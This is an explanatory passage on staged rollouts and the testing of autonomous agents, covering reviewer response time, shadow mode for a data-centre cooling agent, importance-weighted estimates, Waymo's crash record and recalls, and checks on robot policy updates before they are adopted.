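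Reviewers should give a reason for each refusal. A chemist who rejects the wrong reagent because it seems expensive hasn't noticed the mistake and might approve a cheaper pack of the same reagent. The tester should also let reviewers correct a request, since several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting an action.

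When the reviewer's job is to watch and interrupt, the tester has to measure how quickly the reviewer reacts and how far the agent gets in the meantime. If a chemist takes four seconds to press stop, an arm moving at ten centimetres a second travels 40 centimetres in that time. The tester can find this out with an empty gripper and a clear bench by moving the arm slowly and calculating the distance at full speed.

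Evaluators should break down the results by type of error. If reviewers catch 95% of wrong reagents but only 20% of wrong volumes, the laboratory should set a fixed limit on injection volume in the control software. Telling chemists to read the volumes more carefully would use up attention they need for the reagents.

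## Staged rollouts from shadow mode to unsupervised operation

Reviewing an agent's actions takes people's time, so most operators want to supervise less as evidence about the agent builds up. A staged rollout reduces supervision in steps. Before each stage, the operator should write down what the agent must have shown to enter it, what would make the operator take control away immediately, and what would send the agent back to an earlier stage.

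### A plan for cooling a supercomputer

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged rollout for agents that control liquid cooling in data centres. The paper's simulator, also called LC-Opt, is built from a digital twin of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The agents set coolant temperatures, pump flows and valves, and a bad setting on the real machine could overheat expensive servers.

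Operators first train the agent in simulation and build a safety layer that blocks commands that would break temperature or power limits. They then test the agent on a small physical cooling system. Next, they run it in shadow mode in a real data centre, where they only log its decisions and compare them with those of the existing controller. Finally, the agent controls a non-critical part of the cooling under supervision before operators widen its authority.

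This is a plan and not a result. All the tests that Naug and colleagues report took place in simulation, and the plan sets no numbers for moving between phases. An operator could write conditions like these, in which every figure is only an illustration:

| Stage | Enter when | Stop when | Retreat when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The twin predicts recorded temperatures to within 1°C | The twin no longer matches new measurements | There is no earlier stage, so engineers correct the twin |
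| Physical testbed | The agent completes 1,000 simulated days without breaking a limit | Any temperature or pressure limit is reached | The testbed behaves differently from the twin |
| Shadow mode | The agent runs the testbed for 30 days without a stop | A sensor fails or decisions arrive late | The safety layer would have blocked a proposal |
| Limited live control | Shadow mode has covered 60 days, including hot weather, and engineers have reviewed every large disagreement | A server comes within 5°C of its shutdown temperature | Two stops occur in a month |
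| Wider control | The agent runs its first cabinets for 90 days without a stop | As above | Newly added cabinets do worse than the first ones |

After a stop, the existing controller has to take over immediately, so it must stay connected and ready to run.

Stop conditions need checking against the performance of the system the agent will replace. In one of Naug and colleagues' simulations, a conventional controller kept server temperatures between 20°C and 40°C only 77% of the time. An operator who stopped the agent whenever a server passed 40°C might stop it several times a day even if it performed at least as well as the conventional controller.

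The simulations also show why a policy should meet a separate condition before it controls more equipment. With five server cabinets, the best learned policy kept temperatures in range 96% of the time and cut the cooling towers' power use by 13%. A policy trained on five cabinets and then applied to a simulated data centre with 15 still controlled temperature better than the conventional controller, but used 2% more power.

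### What shadow mode leaves out

Suppose an agent in shadow mode proposes raising the coolant temperature at 10:00 to save energy, but the existing controller keeps it unchanged. The server temperatures logged at 10:05 result from the controller's choice, and the agent bases its next proposal on them. The test therefore doesn't show how warm the servers would have become under the agent's control, or whether the agent would have corrected its mistake in time.

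An agent that agrees with the operator on 90% of steps may therefore look closer to ready than it is. If its disagreements are independent, the chance that it agrees on every step of a 50-step record is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. Out of 1,000 such records, only about five show what would have happened with the agent in charge. Real disagreements tend to cluster, so more records may match from start to finish, but these will mostly come from quiet periods when any sensible controller would do the same thing.

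Agreement with the existing controller is also a poor measure of quality, because the operator wants the agent to do better. An agent that always agreed with the controller would save no energy. Engineers have to judge which choice was better in each disagreement, and this is hard when only one was tried.

Shadow mode is still good for finding faults that show up in a single step, such as decisions that arrive too late, misreadings of a sensor the simulator didn't include, or commands the safety layer would block. But the shadow period has to cover the conditions that matter. LC-Opt's installation guide supplies data from a cold day, which leaves warmer weather untested, and so would a month of shadow mode in winter.

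Robotics researchers encountered this problem when they trained robots to copy experts. A robot that makes a small error reaches situations that aren't in the recordings of the expert. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes one remedy, DAgger, in which the robot encounters such situations and an expert supplies the right action for each. A cooling engineer could supply the right actions for an agent during limited live control, but not in shadow mode, where the agent doesn't act and so can't reach those situations.

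### Estimating performance from logs

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how an agent would have performed by giving more weight to the logged records that resemble its own choices. This is called importance weighting. With n records, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ × Πₜ [π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / μ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)]

Here Rᵢ is the score of record i, and aᵢₜ is the action the operator took at step t in situation sᵢₜ. The agent would choose that action with probability π, and the operator chose it with probability μ. The symbol Π means the product of the ratios for all the steps.

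Take a single decision. In a certain situation, the operator keeps the coolant temperature unchanged 80% of the time, with an average score of 0.7, and raises it 20% of the time, with an average score of 0.9. The agent would keep it 40% of the time and raise it 60% of the time. Each logged "keep" gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each "raise" gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. In 100 records, the estimate is

(80 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 20 × 3 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.82

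compared with the operator's own average of 0.74.

Over many steps, the weights become very large. A record with ten raises in a row would have a weight of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so one record with a lucky or unlucky outcome could determine the whole estimate.

A worse failure occurs with actions that the operator never took. For these, μ is zero and the ratio is undefined, but the calculation raises no error because the log contains no records of them to weight. Leaving them out has the same effect as scoring them zero, which is the best possible score if the score measures damage. An agent that would shut off a pump in 5% of situations would get a reassuring estimate because no operator had ever done so.

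Disagreements between the agent and an automatic controller are even harder to score. The conventional controller in LC-Opt follows a fixed rule. It raises the coolant temperature by 0.1°C when no cabinet requests more cooling, and lowers it by 0.3°C per request when there are at least two. It always takes the same action in the same situation, so its log doesn't show what another action would have done and can't be used to score any disagreement. The operator could have the controller vary its settings at random within a narrow safe range and record the probability of each choice. That would provide the missing comparisons, but only for small changes, and it would mean experimenting on the live system.

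The replayed oxidant screen had the same limit, since it could reveal results only for wells that someone had already measured. Some training methods are designed around this limit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a shared policy for 16 two-armed robots partly from logged data, using a method that avoids estimating the value of actions far from those in the log. This keeps training stable, but it can't show an operator what the untried actions would do.

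### Where 275 million miles comes from

Driverless cars have the longest public record of a staged rollout, and the first difficulty was working out how much driving would be enough. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a car would have to drive to show that it was no more deadly than a human driver. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a 95% confidence level.

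The calculation is the same one that showed how little 50 clean runs prove about a robot arm. There the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs was about 3/n, so for a human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the number of miles needed without a death is

n ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a self-driving car goes on sale. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance without a death, and one death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. They also concluded that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles.

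Less severe outcomes are more common, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles. Human drivers in the cities served by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, are involved in an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If a driverless car had no injury crashes, about 800,000 miles would be enough to show that its rate was lower than the human rate.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure, but it doesn't satisfy RAND's test, which requires a record with no deaths and a system that stays the same. The company says it still has too few miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Its results for other crashes are:

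| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that US law requires it to file regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, by the same types of vehicle on the same types of road. Waymo then weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

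People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts its human benchmark by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, a national figure that may not fit its cities. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall only to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags aren't adjusted for unreported crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers.

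The choice of human drivers is easier to dispute, because the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but beating it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. It also can't adjust the benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

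The company analysed its own safety, which is a reason for caution. But it publishes the crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the analysis, and the choice of method alone is unlikely to explain a reduction this large.

The totals are weaker evidence about each new city. In the Atlanta area, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles, which it reports as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time. The evidence for a reduction in all injury crashes there is much stronger. An operator entering a new area has to rely for some time on evidence from other areas.

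### Freeway construction and school buses

The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after their software repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The incidents took place in April and May in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, the two places where Waymo has driven the most miles.

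More than 170 million miles of driving in those two areas had therefore not prepared the cars for this situation. The earlier stages either didn't include enough closed ramps and freeway roadworks or didn't show how the software would handle them. A freeway permit should have its own entry conditions, including tests with cones, missing lane markings and signs that contradict the map. Waymo temporarily restricted where the cars could drive, but only after several had made the mistake.

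A second problem was that Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for school buses showing flashing red lights, then drove past them. US drivers must usually stop for these buses. Waymo changed the software under a recall in December 2025, and in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

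That timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the fix was inadequate. Schools may have watched more closely once the problem was known, and a growing fleet meets more buses. Comparing violations per stopped bus before and after the change would be more useful. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

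According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these violations would have been hard to find in the crash statistics. A test could also have missed the fault by ending too early. If the test scores only whether the car stops for the bus, a car that stops and then drives on too soon will pass, so the trial has to continue until the bus turns off its lights.

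The fix needed its own entry condition, because finishing the installation shows only that every car has the new software. If the old software drove past one stopped bus in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that the new version does better. Waymo could run many of these on a closed track, varying the buses, angles and lengths of stop.

### A car without a steering wheel

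Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that it meets all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA is examining the data behind that certification, including how far the certification depends on Tesla's view that some standards don't apply to such a car.

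The audit shows that a company can start the last stage of a rollout before the regulator has checked the basis for an earlier stage. It doesn't examine how well the Cybercab drives.

Without the usual controls in the car, a safety driver can't take over normally, so supervised trials need temporary controls, a remote operator or a different car. If Tesla relies on supervised miles in another model, it has to show that the results still apply despite differences in weight, brakes and camera positions. Operators of other agents face the same problem whenever they remove an emergency control that was present during testing.

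### Counting interventions

Robots are at an earlier stage. Most robot tests reset the scene after each attempt, which hides errors that build up when nobody resets anything. Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026) instead had robots repeat a task for an hour and counted how often a person had to step in. In a run of T seconds with K interventions, the mean time between interventions is

T / K

An intervention was a task that ran out of time or a run that the operator stopped, for instance with the emergency button.

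In the real test, a humanoid robot took objects from two bins and dropped them into boxes on a moving conveyor:

| Policy | Tasks completed in an hour | Mean time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137 seconds | 83% |
| π0.5, trained on the same kinds of data | 79 | 95 seconds | 68% |
| π0.5, ordinary training | 19 | 46 seconds | 20% |

Even the best policy needed about 26 interventions in the hour, so it was far from ready to run unattended. Staff also gave the robot help it would not have had if unattended. They refilled the bins when the bins ran low and the robot was struggling, and shuffled them after five interventions in a row.

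Time between interventions can mislead when used alone. In simulation, a policy that almost never succeeded still scored about 20 seconds, because the rules gave it 15 or 30 seconds to attempt each task before counting a failure. Training Habilis-β to move faster cut its time between interventions from 72 seconds to 39. But the faster version completed more than twice as many tasks in the same amount of time, so it needed about 16 interventions per 100 completed tasks, compared with about 20 for the slower version.

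Which version is better depends on how disruptive an intervention is. A warehouse that pays for each box packed might prefer the faster robot, while a laboratory with one technician on duty would care more about how often the alarm goes off. Both should count emergency stops separately from timeouts.

### Ninety-six robots at once

Some faults appear only when an operator adds more robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 96 robots worked through a day and completed 9,834 attempts while a shared policy learned from their successes and failures. Twenty-two of the robots had a total of 30 system faults, such as a lost network connection or a bad joint. The researchers grouped these faults, which exclude failed tasks, into 19 events, or about one every 22 minutes.

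A single robot would have had a fault about once every 22 hours of operation. A team testing one robot for a day could easily see none and decide it didn't need a recovery procedure. With 96 robots, a person or an automated system has to handle a fault several times each morning.

Some faults also had a shared cause. Four robots stopped within two minutes of each other when a host computer ran out of memory, and they did not return before the end of the run. Multiplying one robot's fault rate by 96 would not have predicted this kind of group failure.

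The fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults, because the software restarted failed parts while the other robots carried on. When the researchers replayed the day's records as if every fault had stopped the whole fleet for five minutes, the fleet completed 86% as many attempts as it actually had. The ability to stop one robot without stopping the rest is therefore worth testing before a fleet grows.

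Faults were rarer than ordinary failures. The final policy for packing phones succeeded in 98.3% of 120 trials on robots not used in training. At the fleet's pace of 24 attempts a minute, that rate would still mean a failure about every two and a half minutes. People reset the scenes and watched for danger throughout, so the run is weak evidence of how the robots would perform unsupervised.

### Testing an update before adopting it

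An agent that learns during use keeps changing, and it can get worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training with only eight robots lowered the success rate on two tasks, possibly because the robots had not encountered enough different situations.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, built a system called Robo-COP that treats each update as a candidate. A language model plans the task and calls either scripted movements or a learned policy. When the system has collected enough useful examples, it trains a new version of the policy and tries it during normal work, keeping the old one as a fallback. It rejects the candidate unless

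task success with the candidate ≥ recent task success − a set tolerance

and applies a similar test to each skill that earlier updates had improved, where there is enough data. A language model also reviews whether the candidate performed the skills it was meant to learn. This matters because the fallback can rescue a task after the candidate has failed, which makes the overall success rate look better than the candidate deserves.

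In ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP rejected five of 12 candidate policy updates. It succeeded in 73.8% of later test trials, compared with 64.8% for the same system without updates and 65.8% for one that retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every update. Robo-COP also chose when to train, so checking the updates may not explain the whole difference.

The tests on a real robot were smaller:

| Task | What happened to the update | Success without updates (of 20) | Success with Robo-COP (of 20) |
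|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tape | Rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Lidded pot | Adopted | 7 | 14 |
| Mustard and carrots | Robo-COP chose not to train | 8 | 8 |

On the last task, the researchers also forced an update and used it without checking. The agent then succeeded in only four of 20 trials, down from eight. The drop could be chance, but it fits the simulation results, where three of the four tasks whose first candidate was rejected did worse under the fixed schedule than with no updates.

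On the real robot, each check lasted only ten trials. If the old policy succeeds 40% of the time, a candidate that succeeds only 20% of the time still has about a 12% chance of matching or beating that rate in ten trials. Checks on individual skills should catch some of these cases, but a short check is unlikely to reveal rare damage. It also exposes the real workplace to an untested policy, so it is suitable when failures are easy to recover from, such as dropping a cup, but not when they are irreversible, such as shattering a cup that holds the last of a sample.

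While a candidate policy was on trial, the system kept notes on when the policy failed. If the candidate was rejected and the old policy restored, those notes would have steered the planner away from the old policy because of the candidate's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore made Robo-COP mark these notes as unverified after every update or reversal, so that the planner can test them again. Operators who plan to roll back to an earlier version should check what else the newer one has changed.

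### How much evidence survives an update

RAND's calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Few agents meet that condition. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software, and Wang and colleagues update their robots' policy every so often while the robots are working.

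Throwing away the old record after each update would be wasteful, and counting all of it would be reckless. Suppose an agent had n clean runs before an update and has had m since. If each old run counts for a fraction w of a new one, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly

3 / (m + wn)

With 3,000 clean runs before the update and 100 after it, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1% if the old runs count in full, 0.75% if they count for a tenth, and 3% if they don't count at all. No statistical test can determine w, the weight given to old runs, for a new update, but past updates give some guidance. When five of 12 candidates fail their checks, as in Robo-COP's simulations, old successes deserve little weight. A correction to a label on the operator's screen would justify a value close to 1, if the change affects only the label.

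A change to the agent also affects some kinds of evidence more than others. If the chemistry group replaces the language model behind its agent, tests of the arm's force limit still count, because the limit is in the motors, which the update didn't change. The group does have to measure again how often the agent orders the wrong reagent and how often the chemist catches its mistakes, since a better model may make fewer errors but more plausible ones. The simulator's record still counts in part. The simulator may still represent the bench well, but the new policy could exploit a flaw that the old one never found.

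Waymo says it combines miles from different versions because splitting them would leave too few for each, and because recent miles make up most of the total. It relies on separate tests to approve each release. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect on safety, but a bad release may not show up in the average. At an illustrative three million miles a week, a new version that crashed as often as human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes in its first week, compared with the usual two, and Waymo would soon notice. If the new version only doubled the usual rate, it would have about four, which could easily be chance, and it might take a couple of months to be sure.

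An operator can shorten that wait by turning every past incident, including the closed ramps and the buses, into a test that each new version must pass. The operator can also rerun the planted faults used to check a digital twin or a reviewer. After passing these tests, the cooling agent could spend a week in shadow mode and then return to its first cabinets before it gets the rest back. A large update should send an agent back to an earlier stage of the rollout than a small one would.

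Delaying an update that fixes a dangerous fault prolongs the danger. Each week Waymo spent testing a school-bus fix would keep the old fault on the road, but releasing the fix untested could leave that fault in place and add a new one. The operator can avoid this choice by restricting the agent until the new version passes testing, for example by keeping the cars off school-bus routes in the morning and afternoon.
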